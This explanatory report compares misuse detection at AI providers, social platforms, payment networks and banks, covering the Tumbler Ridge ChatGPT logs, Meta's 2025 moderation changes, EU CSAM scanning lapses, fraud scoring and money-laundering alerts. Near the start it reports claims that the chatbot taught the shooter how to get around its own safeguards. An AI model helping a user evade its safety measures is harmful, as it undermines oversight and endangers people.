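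Investigators outside the company have struggled to learn what was in the chats. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The commissioner is also examining whether ChatGPT's replies could have influenced behaviour.

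The provincial government sued in California in September. Attorney General Niki Sharma said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Days later, Mother Jones published some of them. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, says they showed the chatbot teaching the shooter how to get around its own safeguards. If so, the model was weakening one safeguard while another was supposed to detect violence.

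OpenAI has since lost an attempt to keep the logs secret, according to Global News (*OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). In November, Sharma called a further report about apparent conversations on guns "deeply disturbing" (Owen, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'*).

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticises a system in which companies regulate themselves instead of having to report violent threats. Geist argues for more transparency rather than more reporting to the police. Reporting everyone who writes about shooting people would send police to many novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress.

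The earlier rule for acting on a flag also applies here, again with invented numbers. Suppose that of 1,000 people a provider bans for violent conversations, one will go on to kill eight people, and a police visit would have a one in four chance of preventing the attack. If each life counts as $10 million, visiting the future attacker averts $20 million of harm on average. Visiting all 1,000 would then be worthwhile as long as a visit to an innocent person did less than about $20,000 of damage. If only one in 100,000 were an attacker, the limit would fall to about $200, and mass referral would be much harder to justify.

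So the argument depends heavily on how many of the people reviewers ban for violence are dangerous. OpenAI publishes the number of government requests it receives, but not how many referrals it makes over planned violence or how many accounts it bans for violence without a referral. Even with the missing numbers, nobody could say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented this attack. The police would still have needed grounds to act, and she had eight months to change her plans.

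### The missing detection rate

These figures count only what a company caught, so none of them gives its detection rate for live traffic.

The EU's transparency rules come closest to requiring companies to publish a detection rate. The European Commission says companies must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and Maynard notes that the new template has indicators for precision and recall (the detection rate). A company would still need to explain how it measured recall. If staff used a prepared test set, the figure has the same weakness as the laboratory results for classifiers. If they used only content that the software had flagged or somebody had reported, the figure leaves out everything that both missed.

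In the accuracy section of its EU report for 2024, OpenAI cites a 42% improvement in its moderation model on an internal test, using a score that combines precision and recall. The report doesn't give the old model's score, so readers can't tell how accurate the new model is, let alone how it performs on real conversations.

For scams, though, OpenAI seems to have a rough idea of the total. Its scam report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. If "millions" of checks a month means at least two million, people use ChatGPT for scams at least 670,000 times a month. OpenAI publishes neither that number nor the method behind the estimate. If the estimate includes scams that OpenAI failed to catch at the time, the company has most of what it needs to calculate a detection rate.

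## Social platforms: what happened when scanning was cut back

One way to measure how much monitoring catches is to switch some of it off and see what changes. AI providers haven't published such a test, but social platforms have come close to running one. In January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back automated enforcement against milder offences and relied more on users to report them. Companies in the EU have also twice lost their legal basis for scanning private messages for CSAM, in 2020–21 and from April to July 2026.

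Meta's case is the more favourable one for outside reports because a public post may have thousands of viewers, any of whom can report it. A private message may have only one other reader, who may be an accomplice, and a chat with an AI model usually has no other reader.

### Meta's change in January 2025

Meta kept scanning for illegal and severe violations. To make fewer mistakes, it would mostly wait for someone to report a post before acting on other violations, though it kept hiding bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that in December 2024 the company was removing millions of items a day, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting those made to fight large spam attacks.

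Meta changed several other things at the same time. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers more signals, raised the score at which software removes a post, and required more than one review for some removals. The results reflect all of these changes, so nobody can say how much came from waiting for reports.

By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. It removed less content in many categories and found a smaller share of that content before users reported it. Users appealed less often, and Meta restored fewer posts.

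Some harmful content became more common. Meta measures this by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, increases of about 15% and 38% using the midpoints. Meta attributed the rise in bullying to a spike in sharing in March. It attributed the rise in violent and graphic content to more sharing of such content and to its own work to reduce mistakes.

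The later figures for violent content on Facebook are harder to interpret.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (before the change) |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
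| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's explanations for the second and fourth quarters of 2025 are the most useful. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an increase in the violent content people saw to Meta's effort to make fewer mistakes, which is less flattering to the company than blaming the news would have been. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a later decrease to changes in Meta's detection software. If both explanations are right, people saw more violent content when Meta loosened enforcement and less when it improved detection.

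The size of the effect is much less clear. The reported figure roughly doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to a change in how reviewers labeled samples. Meta had explained an earlier increase the same way in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). It also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in the reports after March 2026. So the tripling between late 2024 and mid-2026 doesn't show that people saw three times as much violence.

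Meta's latest *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also shows a decrease. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026, after Meta used large language models to catch violations its enforcement had been missing. By then Meta was extending automation again in some areas.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

A company can halve its mistaken removals without becoming more accurate, by removing half as many posts. If it removes 1,000 posts and 150 of the removals are wrong, its precision is 85%. If it then removes only 500 posts and 75 of the removals are wrong, it has made half as many mistakes at the same precision. Meta did remove less in early 2025, which may explain some of its drop in mistakes.

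By the second quarter, Meta had cut weekly mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. If removals had stayed level, that would have raised precision from 85% to about 96%. The worldwide figures are less impressive. The estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80–90%. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and by mid-2026 it was about 91% and 92%. Facebook's precision may therefore have risen by anywhere from almost nothing to about ten percentage points. Meta's US figures could still be right, since it may have changed less in other countries.

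Precision of around 90% still means many mistakes. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, together over half a million a day. Meta prefers to present them as a share of everything people post, which is less than one item in a thousand.

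Meta's own reviewers produce these numbers. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how they label a sample of the content the company acted on, sometimes with two people checking an item and a third settling disagreements. This is much better than counting successful appeals, because it includes people who never appealed. But reviewers who share the company's reading of its rules may also share its errors. The measurement also covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions, and it concerns pieces of content rather than whole accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's software has deleted whole accounts by mistake and that often only AI handles the owners' appeals.

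The prevalence figures may also understate what happened in the United States, because they cover Facebook worldwide. Suppose Americans account for a tenth of all views, and bullying tripled in the United States but stayed the same elsewhere. The overall figure would rise only from 0.065% to 0.078%, about the increase Meta reported.

### What outsiders found on Facebook

Two campaign groups that had criticised the change studied comments aimed at members of Congress to look for its effects. The larger study, by the CCDH, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments about 100 members, posted in the six months before and the six months after the change, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, as Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and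 threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* breaks the total down: violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, targeted hate from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying from 15,700 to 39,900.

The CCDH sorted the comments with AI classifiers that were about 79% accurate, which may mean that about a fifth of the flagged comments were flagged wrongly. It can't mean that the classifiers flagged 21% of harmless comments, because they would then have flagged over 1.6 million, and the study counted about 102,000. Errors at a steady rate would affect both periods alike and couldn't produce a tripling.

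A more serious problem is that a count of abusive comments goes up whenever politicians get more comments of any kind. A new president took office in the same month as Meta's change, and people had a lot to say to Congress. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, found exactly this in a smaller study. ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) analysed 337,763 comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress between 1 January and 7 April 2025. Antisemitic comments jumped on 4 February from 6.5 a day to almost 30. But the total number of comments rose eightfold, and the antisemitic share stayed about the same by the ADL's account. (Taken literally, a fivefold rise within an eightfold one is a fall in the share.)

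The ADL suggests that Meta had reduced moderation of every kind, which let through more comments of all types. For that to explain the whole increase, Meta would have had to be removing seven of every eight comments before February, which is hard to believe. A surge in political interest is a more likely cause of most of the increase.

Meta replied to the CCDH that the prevalence of hateful conduct did not rise in 2025, according to *Racist comments targeting politicians tripled since Meta relaxed its rules* (2026). Both sides may be right, because comments under politicians' posts are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. Meta's prevalence figure also counts only violations, and Meta had relaxed its rules, so a comment that the CCDH counts as hate may no longer violate them. Neither study isolated the effect of less scanning. That would require applying one fixed definition of abuse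 before and after the cutback, measuring the share of comments that meet it, and comparing the result with a platform or country where enforcement had not changed.

### Why a high proactive rate can go with a low detection rate

Platforms often publish their proactive rate as evidence of good monitoring. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content and found over 97% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). Meta also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

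The proactive rate leaves out violations that nobody caught. Suppose a platform has 1,000 violating posts. Its software finds 95, users report another 5, and nobody notices the other 900. The proactive rate is 95%, but the software's detection rate is only 9.5%. If the platform then makes reporting easier and users report 95 more, it removes almost twice as many violating posts, but its proactive rate drops to 49%, which makes its enforcement look worse.

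*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first figures for the recall (detection rate) of automated moderation that large platforms have reported under the EU's new template. The figures cover the second half of 2025. Facebook reported recall of 52% and precision of 96%, and Instagram reported 73% and 97%. By its own estimate, Facebook's software misses about half of what it looks for, although almost everything Facebook acts on in Europe is recorded as action on its own initiative.

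Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, rounded to two decimal places. That accuracy is compatible with missing half the violations, as a hypothetical example with the same set of figures shows.

| One million posts | Violating | Not violating |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 999,949 |

The software is wrong about 25 posts in a million, so its accuracy rounds to 100%. Its precision is 26 of 27, or 96%, and its recall is 26 of 50, or 52%. When violations are rare, software can be almost 100% accurate by flagging nothing.

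The recall figures aren't comparable between companies. TikTok reported 94%, X reported 99%, and YouTube reported 0.15% for videos and other user content but 99.96% for advertisements. YouTube probably divided by a different total in each case. Each figure also depends on how the company drew its sample. Facebook's precision was 96% in the EU report and a little over 90% in Meta's worldwide report, presumably because the two figures cover different decisions.

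### The same action under different labels

Under the DSA, large platforms report twice a year how many notices they received and how many actions they took on their own initiative. They also submit a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they restrict someone's content, and label whether they acted on a notice or on their own initiative.

But removals prompted by user reports often count as the company's own initiative. Article 16 notices concern only allegedly illegal content, so if a user reports a post just for breaking Facebook's rules on bullying, the template doesn't clearly exclude the removal from the own-initiative total. Maynard finds in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* that most large platforms label at least 99% of their database entries as own-initiative. X labelled all of its entries as following some other kind of notification, and Snapchat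 labelled 72% as following Article 16 notices. So if a user reported the same insulting message on Facebook, X and Snapchat, its removal could be recorded under three different labels.

Companies also contradict themselves, as these figures from Trujillo and colleagues for the second half of 2025 show.

| Company and type of action | In its own report | In the EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, after Article 16 notices | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
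| LinkedIn, after Article 16 notices | 484 | 24,570 |
| X, after Article 16 notices | 388,095 | none |
| LinkedIn, own initiative under its terms | 4.01 million | 0.15 million |
| Facebook, own initiative under its terms | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |

One column shows Snapchat acting on very few notices, and the other shows it acting on well over a million. The two systems count slightly different things, but that can't explain a nearly 600-fold gap. The gap may come from how Snapchat's software fills in the database form. Researchers also disagree about the published totals. Trujillo and colleagues put the own-initiative actions in Snapchat's report at 19.8 million, while Maynard puts them at 11.3 million.

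The data on automation have the same problem. In its report, X attributes 93% of its own-initiative actions to fully automated detection, but in its database entries it describes nearly all decisions as made without automation. Pinterest's figures are 99% in its report and less than 1% in its database entries. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest do report roughly the same number of own-initiative actions in both places, though. But even consistent figures are of little use for comparing monitoring with complaints as long as the own-initiative total contains an unknown number of user reports.

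### When permission to scan private messages lapsed

In December 2020, the EU extended its privacy protections for electronic communications to webmail and messaging services. Many of these services had been scanning messages for CSAM, mostly by hash matching, and now had no clear legal basis for it. In July 2021, the EU adopted a temporary exception that permitted scanning without requiring it. Between those dates, reports to NCMEC about the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to have CSAM removed.

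People's behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in 18 weeks, so most of the drop was probably due to companies scanning less. User reports evidently didn't make up for the reduced scanning. Two people who exchange abuse images have no reason to report each other. A child who is being groomed could report it, but may be frightened or may not realise what is going on.

The EU later extended the exception, but it expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament failed to agree on a further extension. This time, scanning largely continued. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the next day that they would carry on, according to Manaud's *Four internet giants will continue to voluntarily detect child sexual abuse material*. The legality of this seemed unclear. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* described platforms as "no longer able" to scan voluntarily, while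 the IWF thought the law did not explicitly prohibit it. The European Commission declined to comment. LinkedIn and TikTok had joined the other four in calling for an extension in March but were not part of the April announcement, though they may have kept scanning.

The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives figures from five companies on what they found in the EU in 2024. Meta found 1.5 million items, Microsoft more than 5,800, Google 1,824 and LinkedIn one, while the French social app Yubo counted 4,484 cases. Meta alone accounted for about 99% of the total. Neither the IWF nor NCMEC gives a count for the four months of the 2026 lapse in its account of it. Both instead cite the 58% fall in reports during the earlier gap, which was probably much larger than the fall in 2026 if Meta kept scanning.

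The exception was in force throughout 2024, and reports fell sharply that year too.

| Period | What changed | Reports to NCMEC about the EU |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2020 | No clear legal basis for scanning messages | Down 58% in 18 weeks |
| 2023 to 2024 | More messages encrypted end to end; duplicates combined | Down about 30%, from 1.34 million to 0.95 million |
| April to July 2026 | No clear legal basis, but four major companies kept scanning | No count from the IWF or NCMEC |

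With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company can't scan messages on its own computers. NCMEC blames part of the 2024 drop in reports on messaging services that adopted this encryption and stopped looking for abuse. Reports from chat, messaging and email services fell from 831,700 to 344,200, while those from social media and gaming platforms rose, which supports NCMEC's explanation.

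Some of the drop came from a change in counting, because Meta began combining copies of the same material into one report in 2024. The number of files in the reports, which this change should affect less, fell by 23%. Reports of grooming in the EU more than tripled that year, from 32,303 to 106,069, so the lower total doesn't mean that every kind of abuse declined.

### How many of the reports describe a crime

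NCMEC passes reports about people in Germany to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). It sent 205,728 in 2024, of which 106,353 (52%) were relevant under German criminal law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The share was similar in 2023, when 89,336 of about 180,000 reports were relevant, according to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament (2025).

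Even a relevant report doesn't always lead to a case. The BKA's president, quoted in heise online's *Sexual abuse*, said that it forwarded cases to the German states about 16,000 times in 2024 and that 75% of leads allow the police to identify a suspect. These figures are consistent only if many reports concern the same person or if he was counting leads more narrowly. Denmark opened 2,097 cases from 10,918 reports. Ireland received 13,334 reports and recorded 72 charges and summonses, though a charge can come long after the report that prompted it.

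The companies' own error rates are far lower than 48%. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its software flagged in 2024, or 0.54%. Meta's rate was 0.12%, but Meta calculated it by dividing the 1,800 items it restored after appeals by the 1.5 million it had acted on. This counts every action that nobody appealed as correct. Of the 76,900 items that users did appeal, Meta restored 2.3%. Yubo, which looks for grooming and for new images, found that 13% of its automatic flags were wrong.

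Most of the irrelevant reports in the German figure must have causes other than false hash matches. The Commission cites an estimate of at most one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool. At that rate, Microsoft would expect at most about 0.2 false matches from the 9.6 billion items it scanned worldwide in 2024. A classifier may have mistaken a family's beach photograph for abuse, or a company may have correctly found a picture that its own rules forbid but German law allows. The published total doesn't separate these causes, so 48% is not a false-positive rate. Still, each irrelevant report gave the police somebody's name or pictures for something that wasn't a crime.

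Reports from the public aren't obviously better. In the first quarter of 2026, European hotlines confirmed 56% of the reports they received as CSAM and classified more than 43,000 as not illegal, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Latest hotline trends evolving challenges and cooperation Q1 2026* (2026). The hotlines apply a different test from the BKA, so the 56% and the 52% are only roughly comparable. Complaint channels can also attract automated junk. The hotline run by Kinderschutz Schweiz, a Swiss child protection foundation, received 4,472 reports of web addresses in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025, according to the foundation's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The 2024 total was higher largely because of a wave of automated reports. The Swiss federal police found that the reported content was not criminal.

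### Two readings of the same figures

Child protection groups see the 58% drop as lost opportunities to find victims. The IWF argues that fewer reports reflect less detection rather than less abuse, and that software which only compares fingerprints isn't surveillance, since nobody sees a message unless it is flagged. Before the exception expired in 2026, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that investigations could suffer (Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*). On this view, getting 106,353 relevant reports in one country in one year justifies sorting out the other 99,000.

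Critics focus on the people whose messages are scanned. LinkedIn checked more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU in 2024 and found one image of child sexual abuse. According to IWF's *‘Irresponsible failure’* (2026), the Parliament refused to extend the exception because of privacy concerns. Opponents of the permanent law now under negotiation call it "Chat Control". The critics' case is stronger against classifiers than against hash matching. At Microsoft's volume of traffic, a classifier that wrongly flagged one item in a thousand would produce 9.6 million false flags. A fall in reports also doesn't by itself show that the police rescued fewer children.

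Good figures on rescued children could narrow the disagreement, but the EU doesn't have them. The European Commission's total for 2024 was 22,473 identified children, but 19,344 of them were in Germany, whose count includes cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Only Estonia and Sweden, with 13 and 95 convictions in 2023, confirmed that their conviction figures were limited to cases that began with NCMEC reports. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether the scanning was proportionate, but that there were "no indications" that it wasn't. Someone who thinks companies must justify reading private messages would draw the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data. The companies gave the Commission no information on whether they had chosen the least intrusive technology.

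The EU restored the exception on 31 July 2026, and it runs until 3 April 2028. Tar (2026) reports in *Platforms in EU await decision on potentially restoring voluntary CSAM detection rules* that Parliament had first adopted two amendments on encryption. According to NCMEC, the new version does not cover certain end-to-end encrypted messages. If messaging services keep moving to encryption, reports could therefore go on falling even while scanning is legal.

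## Payment fraud: scoring every transaction and learning from disputes

Software scores every card transaction for signs of fraud. Cardholders who later find fraudulent charges on their statements ask for their money back, and these disputes are used to correct the software. They also give the banks that issue the cards a fair idea of how much fraud the software misses. Social platforms and AI providers have no equally good way to tell how much misuse they miss.

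### From the card to the decision

Suppose a woman in Leeds mostly uses her card for groceries and train tickets, and someone else uses it to order a £900 laptop online at three in the morning. The shop's bank sends the payment request over the card network to the bank that issued the card, which has to approve or decline it while the shop's page is loading.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe five layers of checks, based on a system in daily use. The first takes a few milliseconds and checks basics such as whether the card is active and the account has enough money. Blocking rules then refuse payments that look plainly fraudulent. The researchers can't publish real rules, but their made-up example is to refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the details in the request and must be very precise, because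 each mistake turns away an honest customer.

If the laptop order passes both layers, this system authorises it and keeps checking. Software adds the cardholder's history, such as her average spending, how many payments she makes in a day and where she last shopped. A £900 order isn't unusual in general, but it may be unusual for her. Investigators write scoring rules to detect known tricks. For example, a payment made within an hour of one on another continent might score 0.95. A statistical model also estimates the probability of fraud from all these details. Investigators then phone the cardholders with the riskiest payments. If the woman says she didn't order a laptop, they block her card and check its other recent payments.

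Other banks run a statistical model before they answer the shop, so they can approve a payment with a low score, decline one with a high score, and ask for more proof for scores in between, such as a one-time code sent to the customer's phone. The rule for weighing harm against cost explains why the middle option is useful. If entering a code costs an honest customer 50p worth of trouble, asking for one on a £900 order makes sense once the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.06%. On a £10 order, the chance would have to exceed about 5%.

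EU law requires this kind of extra proof for many electronic payments. EBA (2025), a joint announcement by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, reports that the extra proof is still effective against the frauds it was designed to stop. Fraudsters have responded by manipulating customers instead, for example by persuading them to read out their codes over the phone.

### Labels from phone calls and disputes

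Suppose the investigators never phoned about the laptop because other cards looked more suspicious. Three weeks later, the woman sees the charge on her statement and disputes it. Her bank reverses the payment through a chargeback and labels it fraudulent, and it can use that label to retrain its model. If she overlooks the charge, the bank eventually labels the payment genuine, which can train the model to treat similar frauds as genuine too.

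The bank gets a few labels quickly from phone calls and many more late. Online shops that run their own checks have the same problem. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) notes that a shop's reviewers usually decide within minutes or hours, while chargebacks often come late, and that some shops can't afford reviewers.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested ways of using both kinds of label. Their data covered more than 75 million online payments that European cardholders made between 2013 and 2015, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that every other label arrived after exactly a week, though real disputes arrive gradually. The results below are for the larger set of payments, from 2014–15. The last column shows the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks all the payments.

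| What the model learned from | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 25 | 0.94 |
| Late labels and investigators' labels, pooled | 25 | 0.91 |
| Every correct label at once (impossible in practice) | 30 | 0.96 |
| Investigators' labels only | 32 | 0.87 |
| Two separate models, averaged | 37 | 0.94 |

Pooling the labels wasted the investigators' work, because their few labels had little effect among millions of ordinary purchases. Averaging the estimates of two models, one trained on the investigators' labels and the other on the labels that arrived late, found almost 50% more fraudulent cards than pooling did.

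The averaged model even beat the one that had every correct label immediately, at least in the 100 cards that investigators would check. That model was better at ranking payments in general, but most of its training data was ordinary shopping. The investigators' labels came from suspicious payments, which resemble the ones they would have to judge the next day. (The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model with every label learned from one week of payments and the investigators' model from fifteen days of phone calls.)

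Investigators see a very unrepresentative sample, which would normally worry statisticians. The researchers tried the standard correction, which gives more weight to the cases that look most like ordinary traffic, but the model trained on investigators' labels then found 26 fraudulent cards per 100, down from 32 without the correction.

Late labels did little to keep a model up to date. In a further test with labels that arrived after 15 days, a model retrained daily on those labels alone found 24 fraudulent cards per 100 in both sets of payments. A model that was never retrained found 20 in the first set and 23 in the second, while the averaged model found 38 in both. For an AI provider, this suggests that reports arriving weeks after the harm may be less useful for training a classifier than quick answers about conversations the classifier has just flagged. But the investigators got their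 quick answers by phoning cardholders, who knew whether they had made the payment.

### How much fraud gets through

British banks stopped £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 attempted, and failed to stop £703 million, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the industry's trade body. Card fraud cost 5.7p per £100 spent, down from 8.4p in 2016. In the European Economic Area, card fraud amounted to 3.1 cents per €100 in the first half of 2023 and bank transfer fraud to 0.1 cents, according to official figures reported in The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments*.

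The 70% detection rate is measured by value on live traffic and is fairly robust. If cardholders overlooked a fifth of the fraud on their accounts, the true rate would be about 66%. If a tenth of the value that banks counted as stopped fraud came from legitimate purchases, it would be about 68%.

However, the total value of losses doesn't show how many people are affected. Unauthorised losses fell by 5% in 2025, but the number of cases rose by 11% to 3.8 million because criminals now take smaller amounts from more people. The average card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025.

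### Wrongly declined payments

When a bank declines an honest payment, the customer has no charge to dispute. A model trained on chargebacks can therefore learn from the fraud it missed, but not from the honest payments it wrongly declined. Some of the declined customers call the bank, but others use a different card or give up on the purchase.

UK Finance counts the fraud that banks stopped but not the honest payments they refused. Many estimates of those refusals come from companies that sell fraud software. The closest figure to a measured error rate comes from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who found that 63 of the 100 cards their best model picked each day had not been used fraudulently. However, those cardholders would have received a phone call rather than a refusal.

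A bank could measure its mistakes by approving a small random sample of the payments it would normally decline, then waiting to see which ones cardholders dispute. If it approved 1,000 and cardholders disputed 300, about 700 of the refusals would have been wrong, but the bank would have let through 300 frauds to find out. An AI provider could run a similar experiment with suspected spam, but it would be too dangerous with suspected questions about nerve agents.

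### Limits on a shop's dispute rate

Card networks also use complaints to monitor merchants and penalize them. Each month, Visa (2025) adds up the fraud reports and disputes about a merchant's remote payments and divides the total by the number of payments settled. Since 1 April 2026, Visa has considered a merchant's rate "excessive" in North America, the EU or the Asia-Pacific region if it is at least 1.5%, down from 2.2%, and the merchant has at least 1,500 reports and disputes. Merchants that reach these limits have to take measures to reduce their rate. Those that reach them more than once in a year also face a fee of $8 per dispute or fraud report, according to the payment company Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*.

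Disputes can reveal fraud that payment scoring misses. If a shop sells fake trainers, its customers use their own cards and pass every identity check, so the payments look legitimate, and only the buyers know what they received.

The two conditions let a small shop cheat many customers before the merchant limit applies. A shop with 100,000 payments a month meets both at 1,500 complaints, but one with 10,000 would need complaints about 15% of its payments. Visa partly makes up for this with a stricter limit of 0.5% on each acquirer, the bank that handles card payments for a group of merchants, which gives the acquirer a reason to drop its worst merchants. An AI provider could apply a similar limit to businesses that build on its model, but it would need complaints that named the business.

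Some complaints are false, because cardholders can dispute purchases they really made. Visa therefore leaves fraud reports out of a merchant's rate if the merchant rebuts them with strong enough evidence. It also leaves out disputes that the merchant settles early, so a dishonest merchant might keep its rate down by refunding only the customers who complain.

Visa has a separate limit for "enumeration", in which criminals try huge numbers of card details to see which ones work. Visa can detect this from the pattern of requests, without waiting for a cardholder to complain.

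### When the victim makes the payment

Scam victims often send the money themselves, from their usual phone, and pass every identity check. British banks call this authorised push payment fraud. UK Finance counted 248,070 cases in 2025, with losses of £576.4 million, up 19% in a year. It doesn't estimate how much of this fraud banks stopped, so there is no detection rate to compare with the 70%. But the details of the scams suggest that scoring works less well on them.

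Banks are best at preventing fraud that diverts a payment meant for somebody else, as in the earlier example of the letter about a supplier's new bank account. They can check whether the name the payer entered matches the name on the receiving account, and warn the payer if it doesn't. Losses from such invoice scams fell to £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest since at least 2020. Diverted payments of all kinds made up over half of authorised losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

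The other £437 million went to people whom the victims intended to pay, such as people posing as investment advisers, sellers or romantic partners. Checking the recipient's name doesn't help because the name is right. People who trust the recipient tend to ignore warnings, and many begin with small payments that look ordinary. Romance scams averaged 9.7 payments each.

Sometimes a bystander can see signs of fraud that the payment data don't show. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work returned to their bank branch after the roofers asked for another £15,000. The payment data would have shown a second payment to a company they had already paid, but the roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men in the van.

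Victims' reports matter more in these scams, but they can come very late. UK Finance says people sometimes take years to realise an investment was fake, so many of the cases it counted in 2025 began earlier. A prompt report can still save the victim's money, because the victim's bank can alert the receiving bank, which may be able to freeze the payment.

Victims in Britain also have a good reason to report, because since October 2024 banks have had to reimburse most people who lose money this way. The sending and receiving banks share the liability. Victims got back 61% of authorised losses in 2025. In the European Economic Area, by contrast, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, according to FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024*.

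It is less certain whether reimbursement has reduced the scams themselves. An independent evaluation for Britain's payments regulator found that the policy cut losses in its first year. The reduction was £73 million, according to the headline of Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). UK Finance's total rose in 2025, but it also includes payments abroad and by larger companies, which the policy doesn't cover. UK Finance represents the banks that pay the refunds and wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute.

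### Money laundering, where nobody complains

When a drug dealer moves money through a bank, both the dealer and the recipient want the payment to go through, so no customer will dispute it. American banks still have to look for such payments, and must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury about suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more.

The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large American banks, has the broadest figures on how often banks' alerts lead to reports and law enforcement follow-up. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about 4 for every 100 alerts. Law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of the reports at the banks that kept track. If that rate held for all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up on about one alert in 600.

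The institute lobbies for banks, which want lighter reporting duties, but government auditors found an even lower yield at one smaller bank. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020), the bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports, about 0.1% of the alerts. The auditors warn that the 11 banks they studied aren't representative of other banks. The industry usually estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false, and *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) still uses that figure.

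"False" here means only that bank staff saw nothing worth reporting. Some of the alerts they dismissed may have been real laundering, and some of the customers they reported were presumably innocent. Several alerts can also end up in one report. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Court (2026), the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel, told Congress that banks face penalties for reports they fail to file, which encourages them to file too many. Court added that the examiners who inspect banks may not know how the authorities use the reports. An examiner can therefore check a bank's paperwork but has little idea whether its suspicions were right.

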